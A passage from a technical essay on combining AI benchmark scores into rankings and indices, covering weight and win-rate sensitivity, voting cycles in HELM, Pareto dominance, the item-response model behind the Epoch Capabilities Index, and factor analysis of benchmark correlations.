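For seven benchmarks that average scores, this change was to replace some of a task's labels with random ones. This shrinks every gap between models on the task by the same proportion without changing their order, so it is equivalent to lowering the task's weight. Instability, when measured as the share of model pairs that switched order, had a correlation of 0.96 with diversity. On the first Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, 54% of pairs could be reversed, compared with 11% on GLUE, which had a diversity of 0.16.

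Some connection of this kind is unavoidable, because weights can't change the ranking if all tasks rank the models the same way. The search also allowed one task to have 1% or less of another's weight, which few index builders would consider. But even when no task on the Open LLM Leaderboard weighed more than twice as much as another, 13% of pairs could still switch order, and one of the 100 models could move by about 45 places.

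For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models and then added whichever of the others changed that ranking most. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61. In more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the list. But half the list was only two places in seven of the eleven benchmarks, which covered just 26 models each and so had a top fifth of about five.

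Gordienko and colleagues followed up in 2026 with results from HELM, a collection of evaluations from Stanford University. Here the voters are different metrics on the same exam subject. On formal logic, three models form a circle:

| | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

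If faster and shorter answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. The researchers searched combinations of models and metrics and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

Average ranks avoid circular rankings, but in 44 of the 57 subjects the researchers could reverse the order of two models by adding a third. In world history, adding Llama 2, the least accurate of 16 models, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Llama 2 answered faster than Claude 3 Opus but more slowly than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one place and didn't change GPT-3.5's.

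These counts show that such cases exist in most subjects, which is different from how often they occur. Over 198,702 combinations of a subject, a set of models and a set of metrics, majority voting gave a ranking without circles in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The result depends on which metrics vote. With three metrics per vote, the shares were:

| Metrics that vote | Single-peaked | No circles |
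|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82% | 99.9% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 40% | 81% |

The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match an answer's text, so their agreement is weak evidence about an index that combines different abilities. The vote also covers only one subject at a time. An overall ranking requires combining the 57 subject rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies again at that step. Gordienko and colleagues choose the most central ranking.

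### MMTEB and HELM

Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search, sort and compare them. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung et al., 2025) collects more than 500 tests of such models in over 250 languages. The tests include classification, search and sentence similarity, and use different metrics, including accuracy, nDCG and Spearman correlation. The leaderboard treats each test as a voter and ranks models by Borda count. It also shows averages.

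Ranks suit this purpose fairly well, because most users want to choose from the models available today. The number of tests of each kind still acts as a weight, so ten near-copies of one test would have ten votes. To save computing time, Enevoldsen and colleagues repeatedly removed the test whose results the others predicted best, which cut the multilingual benchmark from 343 tests to about 130 and also removed duplicate votes. But if Zhang and Hardt's trade-off holds here, the more varied set of tests makes the ranking more sensitive to new models.

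*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) computes rankings for MMTEB with several multi-criteria decision-making methods and checks how the order changes with the method and the selection of datasets. This is the rank-based counterpart of the sensitivity analysis over weights.

Stanford's HELM moved in the opposite direction, from ranking models by mean win rate on its early leaderboards to using the mean score in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) and on the HELM Long Context leaderboard of the same year. Unlike a win rate, a model's mean score stays the same when other models enter, and it reflects how large the gaps between models are. HELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

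The Long Context leaderboard tests 11 models on five long-input benchmarks. The win rates below are calculated from its published scores, counting each tie as half a win.

| | Mean score | Rank by mean | Win rate | Rank by win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
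| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap ranks. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five benchmarks, but two of those wins are by only 0.001 and 0.007, on tests with just 100 items each. GPT-4.1 mini's two wins are by 0.04 and 0.09. The win rate counts every win equally, so a margin small enough to be noise affects it as much as a larger one.

A model's win rate also depends on which other models are included. GPT-4.1 mini beats Palmyra X5 on three of five benchmarks but has a lower win rate. Maverick has a slightly higher win rate than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the two would tie if Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite were removed.

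HELM's switch to mean scores removed the dependence on other entries but brought back the problem of weights, because benchmarks with a wider range of scores have more influence on the average. Scores on the summarisation benchmark range only from 0.110 to 0.176, while those on one of the question-answering benchmarks range from 0.56 to 0.88. The gap between the best and worst summarisers therefore affects the average less than a gap of 0.07 between two models on that question-answering benchmark.

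### Comparisons that hold under every weighting

A more cautious approach is to report only the comparisons that don't depend on the weights, instead of a complete ranking. Model A Pareto-dominates model B if it scores at least as high on every benchmark and higher on at least one. No choice of weights or units can then put B ahead.

On HELM Long Context, Pareto dominance ranks 25 of the 55 pairs of models and leaves 30 undecided. In some of the undecided pairs, one model seems clearly stronger. GPT-4.1 beats Llama 4 Maverick by 8 to 15 points on three benchmarks and by 1.3 points on a fourth, but it doesn't dominate because it trails by 0.001 on the fifth.

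Dominance is this strict because it allows every possible weighting, including one that counts a single benchmark. A designer can rule out extreme weights. If each of the five benchmarks must have between 10% and 30% of the total weight, only 9 pairs of models remain undecided:

- all six pairs among GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Palmyra X5 and Llama 4 Maverick
- Amazon Nova Premier and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite
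- GPT-4.1 nano and each of Amazon Nova Lite and Amazon Nova Pro

GPT-4.1 comes first under every permitted weighting, but the order from second to fifth place depends on the weights. This describes the results more accurately than either column of ranks in the table above. It assumes the raw units that HELM averages, so a different scale for the summarisation scores could change the number of undecided pairs. It also ignores sampling error, and accounting for that would leave more pairs undecided.

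Jansen and Nalenz (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, develop a method that can decide more pairs without fixing a single scale. The designer states which results are better than others and, where possible, which improvements are larger than others. Let $x_{Aj}$ be model A's results on dataset $j$, on one or several metrics, and let $U$ be the set of all value functions that agree with these statements. A dominates B if

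$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u(x_{Aj})\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u(x_{Bj})\qquad\text{for every } u\in U$$

Suppose A has accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 on two datasets, and B has 0.5 and 0.8. Neither Pareto-dominates the other. But A's better result is higher than B's better result, and A's worse result is higher than B's worse one, so A has the higher average value under any function that rises with accuracy. This assumes that a given accuracy is worth the same on both datasets, which is plausible for two similar collections of photos to classify, but less so for a school exam and a set of research problems.

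Jansen and Nalenz check for dominance with linear programming. They also provide a statistical test, because a different sample of datasets could give a different answer.

Someone who has to pick one model can still get a shortlist from an incomplete ranking. When a majority vote over metrics produces a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Gordienko and colleagues take the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, and the user chooses from it according to their priorities. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning experiments, the vote gave a full ranking on 40. On another 21, one model beat all the others, although there were cycles among the rest. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models.

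## Item response models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages and rankings work best when every model has been tested on every benchmark. But models released years apart may have no benchmark in common, and averaging their available scores would favour the one tested on easier benchmarks. Item response theory (IRT) was developed in educational testing to address the same problem among students who sit different exams. It estimates test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together, and Epoch AI bases the ECI on this method.

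### From a score to a capability

The ECI assumes that the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(a_b(C_m-D_b)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Solving for capability gives

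$$C_m=D_b+\frac{1}{a_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The logarithm is the log-odds of the score $s$. It is 0 for a score of 50%, 1.4 for 80% and 2.9 for 95%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the exponent is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37 on WeirdML and 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97 on ARC-AGI, which gives expected scores of 59% and 72%.

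| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, interpret the slope as a sign of how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If a model solves every task below its level and none above it, and the tasks' difficulties follow a bell curve, the slope is about 1.7 divided by the standard deviation of the difficulties. Under these assumptions, the standard deviation would be about 21 ECI points for WeirdML and 8 for ARC-AGI.

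If the task difficulties don't follow a bell curve, the S-shape can be wrong. For example, if half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are extremely hard, models with very different capabilities would all score 50%, but a logistic curve can't level off at 50%.

### Linking models that never took the same test

Models that have taken two benchmarks connect the models that took only one of them. In this example, P and S have no test in common:

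| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | |
| Model Q | 80% | 10% |
| Model R | 90% | 20% |
| Model S | | 70% |

The log-odds rise by 0.81 from Q to R on both benchmarks, so the two slopes are equal. If we set the old benchmark's slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0, P's score on it implies a capability of 0.41, and R's implies 2.20. R scores 20% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 1.39 below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3.58. S's capability is 0.85 above that difficulty, at 4.43. The estimated gap between P and S is therefore 4.0, and S should score about 99% on the old benchmark.

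With so few links, a small error in one model's score can greatly change the gap between two others. If Q had scored 14% on the new benchmark instead of 10%, which is four more right answers on a test of 100 questions, the benchmark's slope would be 0.53 and the gap between P and S would grow by half, to 6.0.

Real fits have more links, though most possible scores are missing. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of all possible pairs, or about seven scores per model. They left out models with three scores or fewer. Relaxing this rule gave similar results overall but more implausibly high or low capability estimates. The index also keeps old, saturated benchmarks such as HellaSwag and GSM8K, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

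### Choosing a zero and a unit

The curve depends only on the product $a_b(C_m-D_b)$. Expected scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you divide every capability and difficulty by the same number and multiply every slope by it. The data therefore can't determine where zero is on the scale or how large a unit is, so whoever fits the model has to choose both.

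Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Applied to the 2025 values, this gives

$$\text{ECI}=130+20\cdot\frac{C-1.81}{2.65-1.81}$$

GPT-4, at 1.60, becomes 125. WinoGrande's difficulty becomes 86.9 and its slope 0.042, so GPT-4's expected score on it is 83% on either scale.

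The two anchor models have fixed values and therefore no margin of error. Every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them. New results for an anchor can therefore change the other models' index scores. If new results widened the underlying gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5%, a model at 166 would fall to 164.3 without any change in its own benchmark scores.

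### The 2025 fit and the Bayesian version

The 2025 version used least squares, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Fixing the zero and the unit left 253 numbers to estimate from the 1,324 scores. The fit had an R squared of 0.864 and a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

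This R squared somewhat overstates the fit, because part of it comes from predicting that models score lower on research mathematics than on easy common-sense questions. Within single benchmarks, R squared averaged 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on a benchmark for identifying where photos were taken, which suggests that one number leaves out some real differences between models.

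Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, which had an R squared of 0.868. The S-curve's good fit is therefore weak evidence for that shape. The two curves are similar in the middle but differ near the ends, where they can give different distances between the strongest models.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, November 2026) changed the method to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The error bars in the 2025 paper showed how far a value had to move to increase the fitting error by 5%, which doesn't correspond to any probability. The Bayesian version produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's ECI is its average over these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The share of sets in which one model is ahead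 of another estimates the probability that it is more capable, assuming the statistical model is right.

The new version treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ the benchmark's noise, the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With $\sigma_b=0.10$, this is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Each benchmark has its own noise level. The fit also estimates the typical slopes and noise levels, which helps with benchmarks that have few scores.

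| | 2025 paper | Bayesian ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 38 | 59 |
| Models | 179 | 264 |
| Noise | same size for all scores | differs by benchmark, shrinks near 0 and 1 |
| A model needs | at least four scores | at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Anchors | WinoGrande | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |

The requirement of four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 applies after rescaling for chance and known error rates. A model that meets it keeps all its scores, including those near 0 or 1. The model and benchmark counts for the current version come from Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

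### The weights inside the fit

An IRT index has no stated weights, but it still implies rates of exchange between benchmarks. Suppose the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes stay fixed and a model's score on one of them rises by one percentage point. Near a good fit, the effect of this on a least-squares estimate of capability is proportional to

$$a_b\,\mu(1-\mu)$$

which is the steepness of the curve at the model's expected score. For a model at ECI 150, a point on ARC-AGI counts 2.2 times as much as one on WeirdML. At ECI 165, the expected scores are 98% and 83%, and a point on WeirdML counts 3.4 times as much as one on ARC-AGI. Least squares thus shifts weight away from benchmarks as they saturate, without anyone having to decide when to retire them.

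With the beta distribution, however, the assumed noise shrinks as a benchmark saturates and its curve flattens. These two effects cancel for scores close to their expected values, so a point's influence is roughly proportional to $a_b/\sigma_b^2$, whatever the model's capability. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy, a point on ARC-AGI counts 2.6 times as much as a point on WeirdML, both at ECI 150 and at 165.

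Random variation in which questions a test contains does realistically shrink near a perfect score. Shrinking noise is a less realistic assumption for formatting problems or wrong answer keys, which can lower a strong model's score by several points. *A benchmark is a sensor* adds Gaussian noise to the ECI's curve in a toy model. If the noise has the same size at every score, a score of 95% determines capability 5.3 times less precisely than a score of 50%. If the noise shrinks as the ECI assumes, the 95% score is only 2.3 times less precise. The Bayesian ECI may therefore rely too much on nearly saturated benchmarks if their remaining errors come mainly from flaws in the tests.

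Epoch AI describes harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability. That is true for strong models, but a score of zero on a benchmark is little help in estimating how weak a model is.

### Floors and ceilings

The ECI's curve runs from 0 to 1. To allow for guessing and wrong answer keys, a four-parameter IRT model adds a floor $c_b$ and a ceiling $d_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=c_b+(d_b-c_b)\,\sigma\big(a_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

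The three-parameter model includes a floor but fixes the ceiling at 1. Epoch rescales scores to account for chance and known errors, which amounts to fixing the floor $c_b$ and the ceiling $d_b$ in advance.

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, builds the floor into the curve instead of rescaling the scores, so on a four-option test the curve starts at 0.25. Both approaches give the same expected scores, but they treat results below chance differently. Rescaling makes a raw score of 0.15 negative, so the ECI would have to replace it with 0.001, the lowest value it allows. With the floor in the curve, the score stays at 0.15, and its distance from the lowest expected score is an ordinary error of 0.10.

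Assuming the wrong ceiling for a benchmark can hide progress. Suppose a benchmark has ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, but 10% of its answer keys have unnoticed errors. Models at ECI 160 and 170 would be expected to score 86.0% and 89.5%. On a curve that ends at 100%, these scores correspond to ECIs of 154.0 and 155.6, so a 10-point gain looks like 1.6 points. In a joint fit, the estimates of difficulty and slope would absorb part of the error. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes adding ceilings so that the fit doesn't treat saturation as extreme difficulty.

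The fit could estimate ceilings from the data, but only where there are scores near the ceiling. At the bottom of the curve, a low ceiling looks the same as a high difficulty, because

$$d\,\sigma(x)\approx d\,e^{x}=e^{x+\ln d}\qquad\text{when } x \text{ is far below } 0$$

If the best model scores 5% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, halving the ceiling and lowering the difficulty by 3.3 ECI points changes that model's expected score by only about a quarter of a percentage point. But the two curves end up 50 percentage points apart for very strong models. Ho and colleagues had a related problem with new benchmarks on which few models did well, and they think their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

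Even a visible plateau may not show the true ceiling. If many strong models stop at about 85%, the remaining 15% of tasks may have wrong answer keys or may still be too hard for all of these models. It therefore seems safer to fix the floor at the chance baseline and the ceiling at the result of an audit than to estimate either from the scores. Where no audit exists, the Bayesian model could at least treat the ceiling as uncertain, which would widen the intervals for the best models.

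### What to do with a perfect score

A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch clips all scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before fitting. This changes raw scores very little, but the change can be large on the log-odds scale, where 0.99 is 4.6, 0.999 is 6.9, 0.9999 is 9.2, and a perfect score would be infinite.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out the problem less than two weeks after Epoch published the new method. The formula for the beta distribution shows where the sensitivity comes from. If $y$ is the clipped score, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on the expected score $\mu$ is

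$$\phi\,\mu\,\ln\frac{y}{1-y}-\ln\Gamma(\phi\mu)-\ln\Gamma\big(\phi(1-\mu)\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \phi=\frac{1-4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The clipped score enters only through its log-odds, which grow without limit as the clipping point approaches 1.

For a perfect score on a single benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and noise of 0.10, the next table shows how many ECI points the best-fitting capability lies above the benchmark's difficulty. The middle column gives the result of inverting the curve directly, and the last column gives the result of maximising the formula above.

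| Perfect score becomes | Direct inversion | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 21.9 | 17.3 |
| 0.999 | 32.9 | 21.1 |
| 0.9999 | 43.9 | 23.4 |

The beta distribution reduces the effect of clipping but doesn't remove it. Moving the limit from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the estimate by almost 4 points, or by about 10 points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08. A model's other scores usually make this increase smaller. The limit matters most for the leading models, which have more perfect scores than other models and are often only a few points apart.

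Clipping can make a perfect score lower a model's estimated capability. With these numbers, the clipped score of 0.999 fits best with an expected score of 98.8%, so a perfect score lowers the estimate if the model's other results imply an expected score of 99.5%. Least squares didn't have this problem, because a difference of half a percentage point hardly affects a sum of squares.

The same happens at the bottom of the scale, where a score of 0 becomes 0.001. Many weaker models score 0 on the hardest benchmarks, so the lower limit affects how far below those benchmarks the fit places these models.

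For tests with right and wrong answers, modeling the number of correct answers would avoid clipping. If a model's chance of answering each question correctly is $\mu$, its chance of answering all $n$ correctly is $\mu^n$. With 41 questions, this is 0.66 for $\mu=0.99$ and 0.96 for $\mu=0.999$, so a perfect score barely distinguishes between the two values. With 1,000 questions, the probabilities are 0.00004 and 0.37, so a perfect score makes $\mu=0.99$ very implausible. Clipping changes a perfect score on either test to 0.999, which discards the information about test length. A count-based model would still need an extra noise term for differences in prompts and software, and it wouldn't work for benchmarks that give partial credit.

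### Metrics other than accuracy

The beta distribution requires only a score between 0 and 1, not answers marked right or wrong. The benchmark scores in the 2025 paper include average progress through a set of games and the mean rubric score of short stories. The paper generally uses the metric that most resembles an accuracy.

Epoch leaves out Elo-style ratings because they have no such range. They could enter through the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section, with ECI capabilities as the strengths:

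$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma\big(a_b(C_i-C_j)\big)$$

A joint fit could then use the votes without converting ratings to percentages. It would need only a slope for each voting platform, and a platform's slope would be small if its voters cared mostly about style.

The ECI does include METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that Epoch takes these values directly from METR. Since a length of time has no upper limit, it needs a conversion before it can enter a curve that runs from 0 to 1. Two simple conversions show how much depends on the choice:

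| Time horizon | $h/(h+1)$ | Log-odds | $h/16$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| 8 hours | 0.89 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 16 hours | 0.94 | 2.8 | 1, clipped to 0.999 | 6.9 |

Under the first, every doubling of the horizon adds 0.69 to the log-odds. Under the second, the doubling from 8 to 16 hours adds six times as much as the doubling from 4 to 8 hours, and increases beyond 16 hours add nothing.

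The first conversion fits the evidence better. Ho and colleagues estimated capability from 38 benchmarks that didn't include time horizons, and found that it predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R squared of 0.85. A similar correlation would be weaker evidence now, because the ECI is partly calculated from time horizons.

Prediction errors such as RMSE have no upper limit either. A gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers, suits them better than a beta distribution. In a simple gamma-response model, the expected error falls exponentially with capability:

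$$\text{expected error}(m,b)=e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}$$

This solves the unit problem from the courier example. Measuring errors in minutes instead of hours multiplies them all by 60, and the fit can absorb this by raising the benchmark's difficulty by $\ln(60)/a_b$, which leaves the capabilities unchanged. Model B's error of 0.45 hours against A's 0.50 puts B ahead by $0.105/a_b$ on this benchmark in either unit. The size of that lead depends on the slope $a_b$, which the fit estimates from models that also have scores on other benchmarks.

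As written, the formula lets the error fall towards zero, which is impossible if part of the error is noise. If unpredictable traffic alone causes an RMSE of 10 minutes, improving from 12 minutes to 11 cuts the removable part of the mean squared error from 44 to 21, or by about half. In a gamma model without a floor, the same improvement would count as only an 8% reduction in error. The floor plays the same role as the ceiling on accuracy.

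Spearman and Matthews correlations fit the ECI's curve fairly well without rescaling, since 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect answers, though clipping turns negative values into 0.001. Adding 1 and halving the result avoids negative values but gives a model with no skill a score of 0.5. The fitted difficulty would then be the capability at which models begin to beat chance, instead of the capability at which they score halfway to perfect.

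### Missing and selected scores

An IRT fit can handle missing scores if the observed scores explain why the others are missing. If testers skip a hard benchmark for models that did badly on easier ones, the fit already rates these models as weak based on their low scores. The estimates become biased when a score is missing because of its own value, as when a developer runs a benchmark and leaves out a disappointing result.

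Suppose a model scores 50%, 60% and 70% on three benchmarks that all have the same difficulty and a slope of 0.21. Averaging the log-odds puts its capability 2 ECI points above the difficulty. If the developer publishes only the 70% score, the estimate rises to 4 points above the difficulty.

Epoch acknowledges that developers may report results selectively. It tries to limit this bias by running benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too. Of the 59 benchmarks, Epoch runs 13, and 32 come from outside leaderboards. The other 14 rely on developers' reports and are mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so the bias probably affects older models more than recent ones. If it inflated the older models' scores, the ECI would understate later progress. But if all developers exaggerate equally on a benchmark, the fit mostly lowers the benchmark's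 estimated difficulty, and the comparison between their models changes little.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers optimise for the benchmarks they advertise. They compared nine recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported with ten that none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the paper's estimated rate. But random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, with an average p-value of 0.22. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect, and it can't detect differences between developers that cancel out in the average. Epoch notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, so the ECI may understate how far these models trail proprietary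 ones.

### One score per benchmark or one per question

In educational testing, IRT usually uses answers to individual questions. The ECI uses one average score per benchmark, because question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks. One drawback, Ho and colleagues point out, is that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes its questions count about twice as much, because each half enters the fit as a separate benchmark.

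If the model is fitted to question-level data, splitting a benchmark into parts doesn't affect the result, but benchmarks with more questions have more influence. MMLU has about 16,000 questions and GPQA Diamond has 198, so a simple fit would include about 80 times as many observations from MMLU. To prevent this imbalance, the fit would have to account for the way answers within a benchmark tend to be correlated, for example because a model handles the format badly. Deciding how strongly to account for that correlation is again a choice about weights.

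Question-level data make it easier to find flaws in a test. For example, Land and Bikel's method for detecting wrong answer keys can't work from average scores. An average also can't show whether a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly in difficulty or fall into an easy group and a hard one, as in the plateau example.

METR's time horizons are a special case of the question-level approach. As *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using the time a task takes humans instead of an estimated difficulty. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This gives difficulty a unit that doesn't depend on which models were tested. However, collecting human times is expensive, and a task that takes people longer isn't always harder for an AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to reduce that expense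 by predicting human completion times from model performance.

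## Factor models and the number of dimensions in benchmark scores

The ECI assigns each model a single capability, so if models had several independent abilities, the index would blend them. Researchers can look for such abilities by applying principal component analysis (PCA) or factor analysis to the correlations among benchmark scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single unobserved variable, the general factor or *g*, explains this pattern.

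### Principal components

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Converting each column to z-scores removes the units. The next step is to compute the correlation between every pair of columns. If $R$ is the resulting table of correlations for $p$ benchmarks, the first principal component is the weighted sum of z-scores that varies most between models:

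$$\mathbf{w}_1=\arg\max_{\|\mathbf{w}\|=1}\ \mathbf{w}^{\top}R\,\mathbf{w} \qquad \text{share of variance}=\frac{\lambda_1}{p}$$

Here $\lambda_1$, called an eigenvalue, is the variance of that sum. Each later component is the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with all earlier ones. Prediction errors, where lower is better, usually get a weight of the opposite sign automatically.

If every pair of $p$ benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, the first principal component accounts for $(1+(p-1)r)/p$ of the variance in standardized scores. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. If every pair had that correlation, the first component would account for 75% of the variance. Correlations were almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as within a category (0.79).

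The first component could itself serve as an index, but it gives more weight to benchmarks that overlap. Suppose two benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.9 and each correlate at 0.3 with a third. The first component gives the two near-duplicates weights of 0.66 each and the third only 0.37. An index meant to cover different abilities evenly would instead split one share of the weight between the near-duplicates. Real leaderboards contain such pairs. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, on the second Open LLM Leaderboard.

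### Factors, errors and rotation

PCA redescribes all the variation in the scores, including noise. Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved factors $f_k$ produce what the benchmarks have in common, and it gives each benchmark $j$ an error term of its own:

$$x_j=\sum_k \ell_{jk}f_k+e_j$$

The loading $\ell_{jk}$ measures how strongly benchmark $j$ depends on factor $k$. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the error term can absorb a benchmark's quirks, such as an unusual answer format, which PCA would mix into the capability estimates.

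With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If three benchmarks all correlate at 0.64, each has a loading of 0.8, and the factor explains 64% of the variance. The first principal component of the same scores explains 76%. Some studies instead report a factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain together, which is higher still. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

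Analysts often choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only components larger than the corresponding ones in random data of the same shape. They can also hide some scores and check how many factors predict them best. The effective number of dimensions is a related summary, equal to $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$. It is 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and $p$ if all $p$ components are equally large.

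The data don't determine the factors themselves, only the space they span. Analysts can rotate the factors within that space without changing the fit, as in this example with two coding and two mathematics benchmarks:

| | General ability | Coding versus maths | Coding ability | Maths ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of both coding benchmarks | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Loadings of both maths benchmarks | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

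The first two columns describe a general factor plus a contrast, and the last two describe separate coding and maths factors. Both versions imply a correlation of 0.74 between benchmarks in the same subject and 0.24 between benchmarks in different subjects. The general factor accounts for 66% of the shared variance in the first version, while the coding and maths factors account for half each in the second. So whether a table of scores contains a dominant general factor can depend on the rotation. Analysts usually prefer rotations in which each benchmark loads on few factors, because those factors are easier to name.

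### Spurious difficulty factors

Standardising removes units but leaves the shape of the relationship between capability and score. PCA and ordinary factor analysis assume straight lines, while scores flatten near 0% and 100%. Suppose five models differ in only one capability, and their scores follow the ECI's curve with a slope of 1 and difficulties of −3 and 3:

| Capability | Two easy benchmarks | Two hard benchmarks |
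|---|---|---|
| −4 | 27% | 0.1% |
| −2 | 73% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 27% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73% |

Easy and hard scores correlate at only 0.56, because the weak models differ mainly on the easy tests and the strong ones on the hard tests. PCA gives a first component with 78% of the variance and a second with 22% that contrasts easy with hard benchmarks. Psychometricians call this second component a difficulty factor, and here it is spurious. Converting the scores to log-odds makes the relationships between benchmarks linear, and a single component then explains all the variance. Rank correlations also avoid the problem here, since the models rank in the same order on all four benchmarks.

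The effect is stronger for single questions, which models either pass or fail. If 80% of models pass an easy question, 20% pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard one also passes the easy one, results on the two questions correlate at only 0.25. Sha and Zhao found that ordinary correlations on pass/fail data roughly double the apparent number of dimensions. A correction reduced the effective dimensions of BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, from 29 to about 16, and a comparison with shuffled data supported only eight or nine.

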